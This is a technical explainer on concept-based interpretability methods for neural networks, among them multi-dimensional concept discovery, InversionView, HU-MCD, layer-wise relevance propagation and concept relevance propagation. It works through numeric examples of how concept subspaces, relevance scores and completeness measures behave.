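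These maps work at any layer, even in networks without a classifier, because they don't require a class score. However, each feature vector must correspond to a place in the input. Convolutional networks have this correspondence by design. Vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and exchange information among all of them, tend to develop it during training. Vielhaben and colleagues drew maps for one such model, Swin-T, but enlarged them only to 14 by 14, because the model's patches are 16 pixels wide and a finer map would look more precise than it is.

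### Choosing prototypes by length

A map of one image rarely makes clear what a concept is. A strong response on the side of a police van could mean livery, windows, metal or vehicles in general. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore sort test images by the largest value in the concept's map and show the top few as prototypes, each with its map. For the police van class, they used three prototypes per concept and tentatively named the five concepts "windows and livery", "livery", "blue lights", "building" and "tyres".

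The ranking uses the largest value in each image, so one strong cell is enough for a high rank. This suits small things like blue lights, whereas an average over the cells would favour concepts that fill the picture. The ranking also divides the length of the concept part by the length of the image's longest feature vector. Suppose a concept part has length 10 in an image whose longest feature vector has length 20, and length 6 in an image whose longest has length 8. The first image ranks higher on raw length, but the second ranks higher after scaling, by 0.75 to 0.5. Scaling therefore favours images in which the concept makes up much of the strongest response over images that strongly activate the whole layer.

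People still have to interpret the pictures, and their descriptions can be ambiguous. Vielhaben and colleagues compared prototypes for the beach wagon class in two versions of ResNet50 that differed only in their training. The older version's concepts looked like the car body, windows, roof, wheels and street. The researchers described these as narrower than the newer version's concepts, which showed broader views of the car. But in their summary of the same comparison, they called the newer version's concepts the narrow ones. This may be because five concepts covered only 49 per cent of the newer model's class weight vector by squared length, against 89 per cent for the older one. "Narrow" can refer to the area that a concept covers in the picture or to how much of the model it accounts for, and prototypes show only the area.

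### What length leaves out

Splitting a second vector, (0, 6, 1, 2), with the same concepts A and B gives the same part for B, (0, 1, 1, 0), but A's part is now (0, 5, 0, 0). This has length 5, as does A's part of (3, 5, 1, 2), which is (3, 4, 0, 0), so the map of A gives both cells the same brightness. But the two parts point in directions about 37 degrees apart within the plane. A's part of (6, 9, 1, 2) is (6, 8, 0, 0), which points the same way as (3, 4, 0, 0) but is twice as long.

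If the concept is a plane, an analyst can show the direction with colour and the length with brightness. This doesn't work for a subspace of 44 dimensions. The analyst can instead choose one cell, called the query, and find other cells whose concept parts are close to the query's.

The result depends on how closeness is measured. If the query is (3, 4, 0, 0), the straight-line distance is 3.16 to (0, 5, 0, 0) and 5 to (6, 8, 0, 0), so the part with a different direction counts as closer. Cosine similarity, which ignores length, gives 0.8 and 1, reversing the order. Cosine similarity is better for finding cells with the same position within the concept, provided that the analyst leaves out very short parts, whose directions may be mostly noise.

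### Reading an activation from its neighbours

Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, developed this kind of search for language models. They describe the information in an activation by its preimage, the set of inputs that produce nearly the same activation:

B = { x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε }

Here z is the query activation, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place in the network, D is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. Suppose the preimage contains "John is on leave today", "John has a cute dog" and many other sentences about John, but none about anyone else. The activation then encodes that the subject is John, and nothing about what he is doing.

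There are too many possible sentences to try them all, so Huang and colleagues train a small language model, the decoder, to write inputs that would produce a given activation (the query). They run each input through the original network and measure how close its activation is to the query, to find the decoder's wrong guesses. The decoder may also miss whole groups of inputs that belong in the preimage, which would make the activation seem to encode more than it does. To look for such gaps, they listed the possible inputs in one case study. They also added noise to the query to make the decoder's output more varied.

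One test of the method used a two-layer network trained to count how often a chosen letter appears in a string. For a string with three g's, the inputs with the nearest activations partway through the first layer all had g as the chosen letter, but inputs with four g's were about as close as inputs with three. By the end of that layer, only inputs with three g's were within the threshold. In the second layer, the network copies the count to the position where it gives its answer. The nearest inputs there still had a count of three, but the chosen letter could also be c or m. At each stage, the nearest inputs share the information the network has kept and differ in what it has mostly discarded, such as the letter's identity in the second layer.

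However, the interpretations depend on the threshold ε. Huang and colleagues varied ε until they could read coherent concepts from the results, so a preimage's coherence is weak evidence by itself.

### Searching within a subspace

Huang and Hahn, two of the researchers behind InversionView, later used it to interpret the subspaces they had found in GPT-2 Small. Because those subspaces are perpendicular and together fill the activation space, each concept part is a plain projection and there is no orthogonal complement. Huang and Hahn replaced the decoder with a search. They ran the model on 4,000 texts, half of them ordinary passages and half prompts for two specific tasks, and stored nearly 1.2 million activations for each layer they studied. For each query activation, they retrieved the stored activations whose parts in a given subspace had a cosine similarity to the query's part above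 a threshold, usually 0.85. This is simpler than training a decoder but can return only inputs that are already in the collection.

One of Huang and Hahn's queries was the word "a" in the phrase "under a different licence", at the fifth layer. In one subspace, its neighbours were all instances of "a". In another, the words varied but "under" came just before each of them. In a third, the words were all near the 118th position in their texts, and in a fourth, the surrounding passages were about licences and permission. When they moved the query to "different" and then to "licence", the neighbours in the second subspace followed "a" and "different" respectively. This is better evidence than any single set of neighbours, because it suggests the subspace encodes the previous word in general.

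A search over the whole activation space would have been much less informative. An input would be close to the query in every subspace only if it had the same current word, the same previous word, a similar position in the text and the same topic, and few such inputs exist. Long parts of an activation can also dominate the cosine similarity. Suppose that an activation has a part of length 10 in one subspace and a part of length 1 in a perpendicular subspace. If we reverse only the short part, the new activation still has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, although the two are exact opposites in the second subspace.

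Some of the 11 subspaces at the fifth layer were harder to interpret. Five of them encode the last few words in slightly different ways. For a query on "John", one retrieved other first names, while another retrieved only "John". A sixth groups activations by the current word, except that it groups less common words together if they have already appeared in the text. Huang and Hahn suggest that their method may have failed to separate two subspaces in this case. For some queries they also had to lower the threshold to 0.75 or 0.7 to find enough neighbours, which makes those interpretations less certain.

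Another subspace shows the limits of cosine similarity. Nearly all its activations point in about the same direction, so every input is a neighbour of every other. Their lengths mostly range from 10 to 50, but reach about 2,000 at the marker that ends a text, and tend to be small in the middle of a word that the model has split into pieces. Length carries most of the information here, so ranking inputs by length would have worked better. Huang and Hahn couldn't say what the subspace encodes, but it may still affect the model's output. In a test of which name the model would predict, replacing the activations in a subspace with the same pattern at a later layer had more effect than replacing those in any other subspace of that layer.

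The same search gave more specific results in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on statements about Nobel prizewinners. In one subspace, a query on a first name retrieved other first names. Once the name was complete enough to identify an economist, the query retrieved other economists. In a second subspace, a query on the first name "Kenneth" retrieved contexts about literature, the field of the previous laureate in the text. Huang and Hahn propose that the first subspace receives facts about the current name and the second receives facts passed on from earlier names, and they call for more rigorous tests.

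The longest concept parts show the concept at its strongest, but they may all come from one position within the subspace. The parts nearest to a query show what a single position means, so the analyst needs several queries to learn how the meaning changes across the subspace. The search is not specific to language. For an image classifier, the analyst could choose a cell on a red car, rank the cells of other images by cosine similarity within the concept subspace, and see whether the top results show red things, cars or red cars.

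### Replacing the grid with segments

Cells are a poor unit for images in one respect, which is that objects don't follow the grid. A cell may contain half a wheel and some road, and the enlarged map then has a blurred patch across the boundary. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, argue that such block-like regions make MCD's concepts hard to understand. Their method, HU-MCD, keeps the subspaces and the split but takes its feature vectors from segments of the image, such as a wheel or a patch of sky. (Generating a version of the image in which the concept is stronger and mapping the difference is another way to get finer detail.)

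The segments come from a separate network, the Segment Anything Model. According to *Segment Anything* (2023), the model encodes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, separately, then combines the two into a mask that outlines a region. Grobrügge and colleagues ran the model on 400 images per class. For each image they kept the finest division into segments, ignoring any segment that covered less than 1 per cent of the image. They passed each segment through the classifier separately and grouped the resulting feature vectors by sparse subspace clustering, setting the number of groups to the average number of segments per image. They then fitted a subspace to each group.

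Passing a single segment through a classifier is awkward because the network takes a full rectangular image. ACE, an earlier method, cropped each segment, filled the gaps with a uniform colour and enlarged the result, which distorts the segment's proportions and hides its original size. The fill causes problems even without the enlargement. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022) point out in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* that ResNets tend to classify a picture as a maze or a crossword when random squares of it are blanked out. The outline of a blanked-out region can also reveal what object was there.

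Their alternative, layer masking, sends the image and its mask through the network together. At each convolutional layer, an output cell counts as visible if any input cell it depends on is visible. This rule keeps the outputs along the edge of the segment, since discarding them at every layer would soon shrink the segment to nothing. But those outputs also depend on hidden cells, and if the hidden cells were all zero, the sudden drop would activate units that detect edges. Balasubramanian and Feizi therefore fill each hidden cell next to the segment with the average of its visible neighbours, so a hidden cell between values of 2 and 4 becomes 3. They repeat this outwards until the filled band is as wide as the layer's filter. When the network averages over the grid at the end, they divide by the visible fraction so that a segment doesn't produce a small activation just because it is small.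 With layer masking, ResNet50 still classified more than 70 per cent of ImageNet images correctly when random squares hid half of each image.

HU-MCD changes the first step by letting the first layer process the original image and masking only after it, so the network also sees a narrow strip around each segment. The Segment Anything Model's masks fit closely around objects, and ResNet50's first filter is 7 pixels wide. Grobrügge and colleagues reason that filling a band of that width around a tyre could leave a nearly uniform patch without the tyre's shape. For a large background segment, the visible strip could reveal the outline of the missing object, so they shrink any segment that covers more than a quarter of the image by the width of the filter. They acknowledge that this compromise is imperfect.

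The split works as before, but gives one length per concept for each segment. The map has a uniform value within each segment, and its edges follow the objects. HU-MCD divides an image into concepts by assigning each segment to the concept with the longest part. A concept's prototypes are the segments where its part is longest. For the class "tailed frog", one concept was human hands, which often appear in photographs of these frogs. Participants in a user study found HU-MCD's concepts easier to recognise than MCD's, and HU-MCD also did better in tests that delete concepts from images.

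HU-MCD's maps are sharper, but the concepts they show may differ from those the network expresses when it sees the full image. In MCD, the feature vectors come from the network's normal processing of the whole image, so a cell on a wheel may also reflect the car around it. In HU-MCD, the network processes the wheel almost in isolation, so the map shows which concepts each segment would express by itself.

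The choice of segments also affects which concepts the method can find. *ConceptScope* (2025) criticises HU-MCD for missing textures, colours and subtypes of objects. According to the paper, HU-MCD typically finds "airplane", "airplane tail" and "sky", while ConceptScope's method separates commercial from military aircraft and landing from flying. That method uses a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to rebuild activations from a few active entries in a large dictionary of directions. The criticism comes from a paper proposing a competing method, but it is plausible because a segment of a red car always includes the car's shape along with its colour.

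The finer distinctions may still exist inside HU-MCD's subspaces. If airliners and military jets point in different directions within the "airplane" subspace, their components in it can still have the same length, and a ranking by length would mix them. Searching for the nearest segments within the subspace could separate them, but Grobrügge and colleagues chose their prototypes by length alone.

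## Attributing a prediction at the final layer

The length of a concept part shows how strongly the network expresses a concept, but not whether the concept raises or lowers a class's score. At the last grid layer of many image classifiers, an analyst can calculate this effect exactly, because the only remaining steps are averaging over the grid and taking one weighted sum. Both steps are linear, so splitting the feature vector into parts also splits the score.

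ICE, a method from 2021, attributes a prediction at the final layer to single concept directions. *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues, 2026) gives its formula. ICE describes each feature vector as a sum of concept directions with non-negative coefficients. It multiplies a concept's average coefficient over the grid by a number that depends only on the concept and the class. If "stripes" has an average coefficient of 2 and its number for "zebra" is 3, stripes contribute 6 to the zebra score. A single number is not enough for a subspace, because relevance then also depends on the direction of the concept part.

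### From concept parts to relevances

Let φ̄ be the average of the feature vectors over the grid, w the vector of class weights and b the bias, a constant that the network adds to the score of that class. The class score is

s = φ̄ · w + b

MCD splits φ̄ into one part for each concept and one part in the orthogonal complement. Multiplying every part by w gives

s − b = φ̄₁ · w + φ̄₂ · w + … + φ̄ₙ · w + φ̄⊥ · w

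Vielhaben and colleagues define the relevance of concept l as its term in this sum, rₗ = φ̄ₗ · w. The relevances add up to the class score without the bias, which is the completeness property. The same calculation gives a relevance for each cell:

rₗ(i, j) = φₗ(i, j) · w

At each cell, the relevances of all the concepts and the complement add up to φ(i, j) · w. Averaging one concept's relevances over the grid gives its relevance for the whole image, because splitting the vectors and then averaging gives the same result as averaging them and then splitting.

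The four-dimensional example from the previous section illustrates both sums. Concept A is the plane of the first two axes, concept B is the line through (0, 1, 1, 0), and the complement is the fourth axis. Let the class weights be (2, −1, 3, 0.5), and suppose the image has only two cells.

| | A | B | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell with (3, 5, 1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Cell with (0, 6, 1, 2) | −5 | 2 | 1 | −2 |
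| Whole image | −1.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

A's parts in the two cells, (3, 4, 0, 0) and (0, 5, 0, 0), are equally bright on the activation map. Their relevances are 2 and −5, because the class has a positive weight on the first axis and a negative weight on the second. B has only one direction and the same coefficient in both cells, so its relevance is also the same.

Vielhaben and colleagues draw a relevance heatmap by enlarging the grid of relevances to the size of the image, as they do for activation maps. The colours must distinguish positive from negative values. The heatmaps of all the concepts and the complement add up to the class activation map, an older kind of heatmap that shows which places count for or against a class. MCD therefore divides that map by concept, so an analyst can see what the network found in a place as well as how much the place mattered.

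The heatmaps only work for networks that average over a grid before the final weighted sum, as ResNets, Inception networks and Swin-T do. Some vision transformers base their prediction on one extra vector instead. An analyst can still split that vector's score among concepts but can't make a heatmap, because the vector has no grid cells.

HU-MCD uses the same formula but replaces cells with segments. The network processes each segment separately, so a segment's relevances add up to the score that the segment gets by itself. These scores don't necessarily combine into the score of the whole picture, because the network applies many non-linear steps before the final layer.

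### The police van

Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the method with a picture that the more recently trained ResNet50 classifies as a police van. Of the five concepts described in the previous section, "windows and livery" and "livery" account for most of the class score. The other three, including "building", also have positive relevance, and only the complement's relevance is negative. The five concepts therefore add up to more than the class score without its bias, and the complement lowers the total to that score.

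An activation map would show that the complement is slightly active in the picture, but not that this activity counts against "police van", because it shows only lengths. "Building" has positive relevance even though a building is not part of a van. If the name is right, the network treats an urban setting as evidence for the class. An analyst would want to check whether it does so in other pictures, since a police van in a field should get the same label.

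The number of concepts that share the relevance depends on the clustering method. For a picture of a golden retriever, four of the five concepts from subspace clustering had notable relevance, as did all three from k-means. With either of the methods that make concepts perpendicular, one concept received nearly all the relevance.

### Why the shares are not unique

In this table, we change only B in the four-dimensional example. The network, the feature vector (3, 5, 1, 2) and the plane A are the same in every row.

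| Direction of B | A | B | Complement | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 3, 1, 0) | 4 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, −2, 1, 0) | −1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| No concept B | 1 | – | 4 | 5 |

Dropping B reduces A's relevance from 2 to 1, and tilting B can make A's relevance negative, while the sum stays at 5. Relevance, like strength, therefore depends on the other concepts in the set. An analyst who wants to know whether the network "uses" A should check that the answer holds for a different choice of other concepts.

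This ambiguity also affects what it means to remove a concept. If we subtract A's part, (3, 4, 0, 0), the class score falls by 2. If we instead set both of A's axes to zero, it falls by only 1, because this also deletes the component that B has along the second axis. Both are reasonable ways to remove A, and they would be identical if the concepts were perpendicular.

Once the analyst has fixed the set of concepts, the different ways of attributing a score mostly agree. Kůr and colleagues consider three: adding a concept to an empty representation, deleting it from the full one, and multiplying it by the gradient. They prove that all three give the same result, including for concepts of several dimensions, when every step from the concepts to the score is linear apart from added constants. In the example, adding A's part to an empty vector raises the score by 2, deleting it from the full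 vector lowers the score by 2, and multiplying it by the gradient, w, also gives 2. Vielhaben and colleagues note that the relevances are also Shapley values, which average what a concept adds over every order of adding the concepts. In a plain sum, each concept adds the same amount whatever the order.

*A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) proves a related result for single directions. At this layer, deleting concepts in the order ranked by any of four common attribution methods lowers the class score at least as fast as any other order. These results settle how to attribute a score to given concepts at the final layer, but they don't help to choose the concepts.

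The calculation also assumes that zero activation is the right point of comparison. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead uses an artificial input for which the network's prediction is highly uncertain. A concept's contribution is then a fixed class weight times the difference in the concept's strength between the image and this baseline. The choice of baseline can greatly change the contributions. Suppose we explain why the cell with (3, 5, 1, 2) scores 5 by comparing it with the cell with (0, 6, 1, 2), which scores −2. A accounts for the entire difference of 7. B, which had a relevance of 2 measured from zero, now has none because it is equally strong in both cells.

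### What separates two classes

A concept can have high relevance for the winning class without explaining why that class won. Suppose a rival class has weights (2, −1, 1, 0.5). For the feature vector (3, 5, 1, 2), A's relevance is 2 for both classes, while B's is 2 for the original class and 0 for the rival. Ignoring the biases, the scores are 5 and 3, and the whole difference comes from B.

*Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides each concept's importance for a pair of classes into its support for one and its suppression of the other. One pair was beagle and English foxhound, which the network often confuses. Several concepts raised both the beagle and foxhound scores a lot. A list of the most relevant concepts for "beagle" would put them near the top, although they do little to distinguish the two breeds.

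Relevance for the difference between two classes is also better defined than relevance for a single class. Many classifiers turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between class scores. If we subtract (0, 0, 2, 0) from the weights of every class, all the scores for a given image change by the same amount and the probabilities don't change. But B's relevance for the original class falls from 2 to 0, and its relevance for the rival falls from 0 to −2, so the difference is still 2. MCD needs no extra theory to calculate this difference, because the analyst can replace w in the formula with the difference between the two classes' weight vectors.

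### The completeness score

The complement always takes up whatever the concepts leave out, so the relevances would sum to the score even if the concepts were useless. Vielhaben and colleagues therefore measure how much of the class weight vector the concepts cover:

η = 1 − |w⊥|² ÷ |w|²

Here w⊥ is the part of w in the complement. In the example, |w|² is 14.25 and |w⊥|² is 0.25, so the completeness score is 0.98. The score would be 0.35 with only concept A and 0.14 with only B. The pair scores much more than the sum of these because it also covers the third axis, which B alone covers only in combination with the second axis.

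The completeness score is calculated without images, so the concepts' share of a particular prediction can differ from it. The concepts in the example cover 98 per cent of the weight vector by squared length, but for the feature vector (3, 5, 1, 2) the complement contributes 1 of the 5 points, or 20 per cent. The class has a small weight on the fourth axis, but the feature vector's component there is large enough to produce this contribution. An analyst should check the complement's relevance for each image, even when the completeness score is high.

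Other researchers use "completeness" for a property of the outputs. In Kůr and colleagues' framework, concepts are complete if some function of them could reproduce the model's predictions. Many methods have no complement, so their contributions add up to the score of a rebuilt feature vector rather than the real one. Kůr and colleagues prove that, when the steps after the concepts are linear, the error in the score is at most the error in rebuilding the vector times the steepest rate at which the score can change. If we drop the complement in the example, the rebuilt vector is (3, 5, 1, 0), which is off by 2, and the steepest rate is |w|, or about 3.8. The bound is therefore about 7.5, while the score is off by only 1. The bound is larger because it covers any missing part of that size, including one that points along w.

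It is tempting to divide the completeness score among the concepts in order to rank them for a class as a whole. We can split w in the same way as a feature vector:

(2, −1, 3, 0.5) = (2, −4, 0, 0) + (0, 3, 3, 0) + (0, 0, 0, 0.5)

The squared lengths of these parts are 20, 18 and 0.25. They add up to 38.25, more than the whole vector's squared length of 14.25, because A's part and B's part partly cancel. The difference is the cross term, twice the dot product of those two parts, which is −24. Without it, A alone would seem to account for 140 per cent of the weight vector's squared length.

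Vielhaben and colleagues include the cross term in their formula and propose limits on its size. They assume that the angle between two weight parts lies between the smallest and largest principal angles of their subspaces. That assumption fails here because the only principal angle between A and B is 45 degrees, while the two weight parts are about 129 degrees apart. Using 45 degrees in the formula gives a total of about 65. The analyst already has the weight parts, so calculating their dot products directly is safer.

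If the concepts are perpendicular, the cross terms vanish and the squared lengths give shares that add up to 100 per cent. Turning B onto the third axis gives squared lengths of 5 for A, 9 for B and 0.25 for the complement, or 35, 63 and 2 per cent of the total. The lengths have to be squared, although Vielhaben and colleagues describe the unsquared ratios |wₗ| ÷ |w| as adding up to the completeness score. Here those ratios are 0.59 for A and 0.79 for B, which add up to more than 1.

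One solution for concepts at other angles is to treat w as a feature vector and calculate its relevances, wₗ · w. These are 8 for the original A, 6 for the original B and 0.25 for the complement, which add up to 14.25. The shares of A and B, 56 and 42 per cent, add up to the completeness score. The shares still depend on the choice of concepts, as any shares do, and can be negative.

### Fewer concepts, but not fewer dimensions

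Vielhaben and colleagues argued in 2023 that subspaces make explanations more concise. Their evidence is the comparison of clustering methods on ResNet50, in which each method used enough concepts to reach a completeness score of 0.5. The totals in the last column are approximate because each is the product of the two averages.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
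| MCD with subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 212 |
| MCD with k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 202 |
| ICE with PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 147 |

The claim is right about the number of concepts. MCD needs about one-thirtieth as many as ICE, and 147 heatmaps per class are too many to study. But MCD's concepts take up more dimensions in total. A random subspace with 212 of the layer's 2,048 dimensions would cover about 10 per cent of the weight vector by squared length, and one with 147 dimensions about 7 per cent. All three methods cover far more than that, and PCA covers the most per dimension.

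We could make ICE look more concise than MCD by relabelling its output. If we sort the 147 directions into five arbitrary bundles of about 29 and call each bundle a concept, the explanation has five concepts and the completeness score is still 0.5. This explanation would be poor because the directions in a bundle may have nothing in common, which counting concepts doesn't measure. MCD's advantage, where it has one, is that its subspaces group directions that belong together, such as those for the colourful basketball shirts that PCA splits up.

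An even simpler case shows that a high completeness score with few dimensions proves little. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, rewrite the final layer as a projection onto the class's weight vector, scaled to length 1, times the vector's original length. If we call that direction a concept, the explanation has the fewest dimensions possible, one, and a completeness score of 1. But it only restates the prediction, because the concept's relevance is the entire class score without the bias.

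The comparison doesn't rule out single directions in general either, because it tested ICE only with PCA. ICE can also use non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds each feature vector only by adding directions. Fel and colleagues compared the two methods on the last layer of three classifiers. Non-negative matrix factorisation gave much more consistent concepts than PCA across different subsets of the images, although it rebuilt the activations slightly less accurately.

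A short list of concepts is useful only if readers can tell them apart. In a user study by Grobrügge and colleagues, 41 people saw a picture with one concept highlighted and had to match it to one of five concepts from the same class. They chose correctly 31 per cent of the time for MCD and 70 per cent for HU-MCD, while guessing would give 20 per cent. Participants marked about half of MCD's concepts as recognisable, and the researchers attribute the poor matching to similarity between concepts within a class. This weakens the case for conciseness more than the number of dimensions does, since readers who confuse the concepts can't use their separate relevances.

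### Comparing three networks

Vielhaben and colleagues also used the completeness score to compare networks. For the "beach wagon" class, five concepts gave a score of 0.89 for the original ResNet50 and 0.49 for the more recently trained version. Swin-T scored 0.84. The original ResNet50 also scored higher than the newer version across the ten classes. The newer version scored lower with 30 concepts than the original did with three, even though the 30 concepts filled much more of the activation space. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the newer version has a richer feature space. It is also somewhat more accurate on these classes, at 84 per cent compared with 80 per cent for the original and 86 per cent for Swin-T.

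The similar scores of Swin-T and the original ResNet50 are hard to interpret without taking the number of dimensions into account, because Swin-T's final layer has only 768. A random subspace of 200 dimensions would cover about 26 per cent of a weight vector in that layer, but only 10 per cent in ResNet50's. Vielhaben and colleagues plot the completeness score against the total number of dimensions, which helps, but the same total is still a larger fraction of Swin-T's space.

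The two versions of ResNet50 have layers of the same size, so this problem doesn't arise for them. But the completeness score counts all directions equally, even those along which the activations hardly vary. Suppose every feature vector in the four-dimensional example had a zero in its last coordinate. Raising the class weight on that axis from 0.5 to 5 would change no prediction, but the completeness score would fall from 0.98 to 0.36. The newer ResNet50's low score could therefore mean that it relies on many more features, or that its weight vectors extend along directions that rarely affect a prediction. Comparing the complement's relevance across many images would help distinguish these explanations.

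Training may also affect the weights separately from the features. The newer version was trained with a multi-label loss, which lets several classes be correct at once. In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues trained new final layers on the same pretrained networks, using either cross-entropy, which makes the classes compete, or binary cross-entropy, which judges each class separately. Binary cross-entropy made the explanations significantly more specific to each class, even though the features were the same. Researchers could measure how much of the gap between the completeness scores of 0.89 and 0.49 comes from the features by training a new final layer on each version of ResNet50 with the same loss and recalculating the scores.

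## Attributing a prediction at an earlier layer

At the last grid layer of a ResNet, an analyst can multiply each concept part by the class weights to get its relevance. Some concepts are easier to isolate further back. Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, matched units in VGG16 with labelled concepts. Under a strict criterion, the last grid layer had units for 24 textures, 31 objects and 11 scenes, while a layer one block earlier had units for 22 textures, 10 objects and one scene. The earlier layer also has a finer grid, so its maps are more precise. However, attributing a prediction there is harder because many non-linear steps lie between that layer and the class score.

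### Why the linear formula fails

The commonest non-linear step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose concepts A and B both have strength 2, and the only remaining step adds the two strengths, subtracts 3 and applies a ReLU. The class score is then 1. At the final layer, the common ways of attributing a score to given concepts agree, but here they don't:

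| Way of attributing the score | A | B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the concept to an empty representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the concept from the full representation | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiply the concept by the gradient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Neither concept is strong enough to produce a score alone, so adding it to an empty representation has no effect. Deleting either one reduces the score to zero. Only the Shapley values, which average over both orders of adding the concepts, sum to the score. To calculate them exactly, the analyst must score every combination of contributors, which is feasible for five concepts but not for thousands of pixels.

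No fixed vector could replace the class weights either, because a concept's effect on the score depends on the image. For example, if A and B both had strength 1, the ReLU would output zero, and a small change in either would not change its output.

### Passing relevance backwards through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score one layer at a time, in a single backward pass. It starts by giving the class unit a relevance equal to its score. Each unit then passes its relevance to the units that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

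Rⱼ = Σₖ (aⱼwⱼₖ ÷ Σᵢ aᵢwᵢₖ) Rₖ

Here aⱼ is the activation of unit j in the lower layer, and wⱼₖ is the weight of its connection to unit k in the upper layer. If unit k has a relevance of 10 and its two inputs contribute 6 and −1, they receive relevances of 12 and −2. Repeating this down to the pixels gives a heatmap whose values sum to the class score if the network has no biases. A bias receives a share of the relevance as if it were another input. In the example with A and B, the concepts get 2 each and the constant gets −3.

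The rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. With contributions of 6 and −5, a relevance of 10 is split into 60 and −50. A common variant, LRP-γ, increases the positive weights by a fraction γ before splitting the relevance. With γ = 0.25, the contributions become 7.5 and −5, and the inputs receive 30 and −20.

The analyst's choice of γ affects the heatmap. For NFNet-F0, a more recent classifier than VGG16, Chormai and colleagues found that γ = 0.01 did slightly better than 0.1 in a patch-flipping test of faithfulness, but they used 0.1 because the heatmaps were less noisy. How clean an LRP heatmap looks is therefore weak evidence that it matches the network's computation.

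### Filtering the relevance through chosen units

An LRP heatmap combines the contributions of all concepts. Concept relevance propagation (CRP), a method from 2023, separates them by filtering the backward pass. The analyst propagates relevance down to a chosen layer, sets it to zero for all units except the ones of interest, and continues propagating the rest to the pixels. In a convolutional network, choosing a unit means choosing it in every cell of the grid. The resulting heatmap shows which pixels contributed to the score through the chosen units.

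When a network classified a bird as a northern flicker, the ordinary heatmap highlighted mainly the head but did not show whether the head's colour or shape mattered. Filtered heatmaps distinguished two units that both responded to the head, one for red spots and one for black eyes. They also showed that the dotted texture of the body contributed more than either.

Analysts can filter at several layers in the same pass to see what a concept consists of. For a picture of a bee-eater, much of the relevance of an "animal on branch" unit came from lower-layer units for horizontal wood and colourful feathers.

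CRP's developers also choose prototypes by ranking images on a unit's relevance to a class instead of its activation. In one version of VGG16, several units responded to a watermark on a picture of a safe. The images that activated these units most suggested that they respond to white strokes in general, but the images in which they were most relevant showed written characters. One of the units was also relevant to whistles, mops and can openers, because some pictures of those objects carry similar watermarks. But the same unit picked up whiskers for pumas and the web for spider webs.

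Choosing prototypes by relevance can hide part of a concept that has several dimensions. If an analyst ranks images by how much the hue plane contributes to "fire engine", the top images will all be red. The analyst still needs prototypes chosen by strength or position to see the other colours.

A study of grouped units shows how activation strength differs from relevance. The developers of CRP clustered VGG16's units by the similarity of their activations and found a cluster for buttons, keys and small tiles. Four of its units activated in partly similar places on pictures of remote controls and laptops. For "remote control", the two units for round buttons had mostly positive relevance, and one for keyboard keys had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. The fourth unit had little relevance to either class but was highly relevant to "typewriter keyboard".

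A "button" subspace would produce this pattern. All four units contribute to its strength, while the kind of button corresponds to a position within it, and each class gives positive weight to different positions. If an analyst merged the units and reported only their total relevance, the positive and negative shares would cancel. CRP can show this for groups of whole units, but it can't filter through a direction that mixes units unless that direction is separate somewhere in the network.

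### Inserting a layer for the concepts

Chormai and colleagues create such a place by inserting an extra layer. Let a be the feature vector at one cell, with D activations. The inserted layer uses a D × D matrix U whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors. The columns form blocks U₁, U₂ and so on, and each block spans one concept subspace. The layer first calculates the coordinates of a within each subspace,

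hₖ = Uₖᵀa

and then adds the concept parts back together:

a′ = U₁h₁ + U₂h₂ + … = a

The output equals the input because the subspaces are perpendicular and together span the whole space. The rest of the network therefore computes the same score as before, but relevance propagated back to the pixels now passes through the concepts.

The analyst runs LRP from the class score down to a′, which gives every unit j a relevance Rⱼ. Dividing by the activations gives the context vector c:

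cⱼ = Rⱼ ÷ aⱼ

The context value cⱼ is zero for inactive units. A unit with an activation of 3 and a relevance of 6 has a context value of 2, so each point of its activation accounts for 2 points of the score.

One more LRP step takes the relevance from the units to the concepts. Concept k contributes hₖ · (Uₖ)ⱼ to the activation of unit j, where (Uₖ)ⱼ is the jth row of its block. Its share of that unit's relevance is this contribution times cⱼ. Summing over the units gives

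Rₖ = Σⱼ hₖ · (Uₖ)ⱼ cⱼ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc)

The relevance of a concept is the dot product of the feature vector and the context vector c after projecting both onto the concept's subspace. At ResNet50's last grid layer, c is the class weight vector w divided by the number of cells, and the formula reduces to MCD's for perpendicular concepts. At earlier layers, c can differ between cells and between images.

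In a second pass, the analyst keeps the relevance of one concept at the inserted layer, sets the others to zero and runs LRP down to the pixels. Repeating this for every concept gives a separate heatmap for each one. A pixel on a basketball might get 0.3 through a "ball" concept and −0.1 through a "faces" concept. Under reasonable assumptions about the network and the LRP rules, a pixel's values across all the concept heatmaps add up to its value in the ordinary heatmap.

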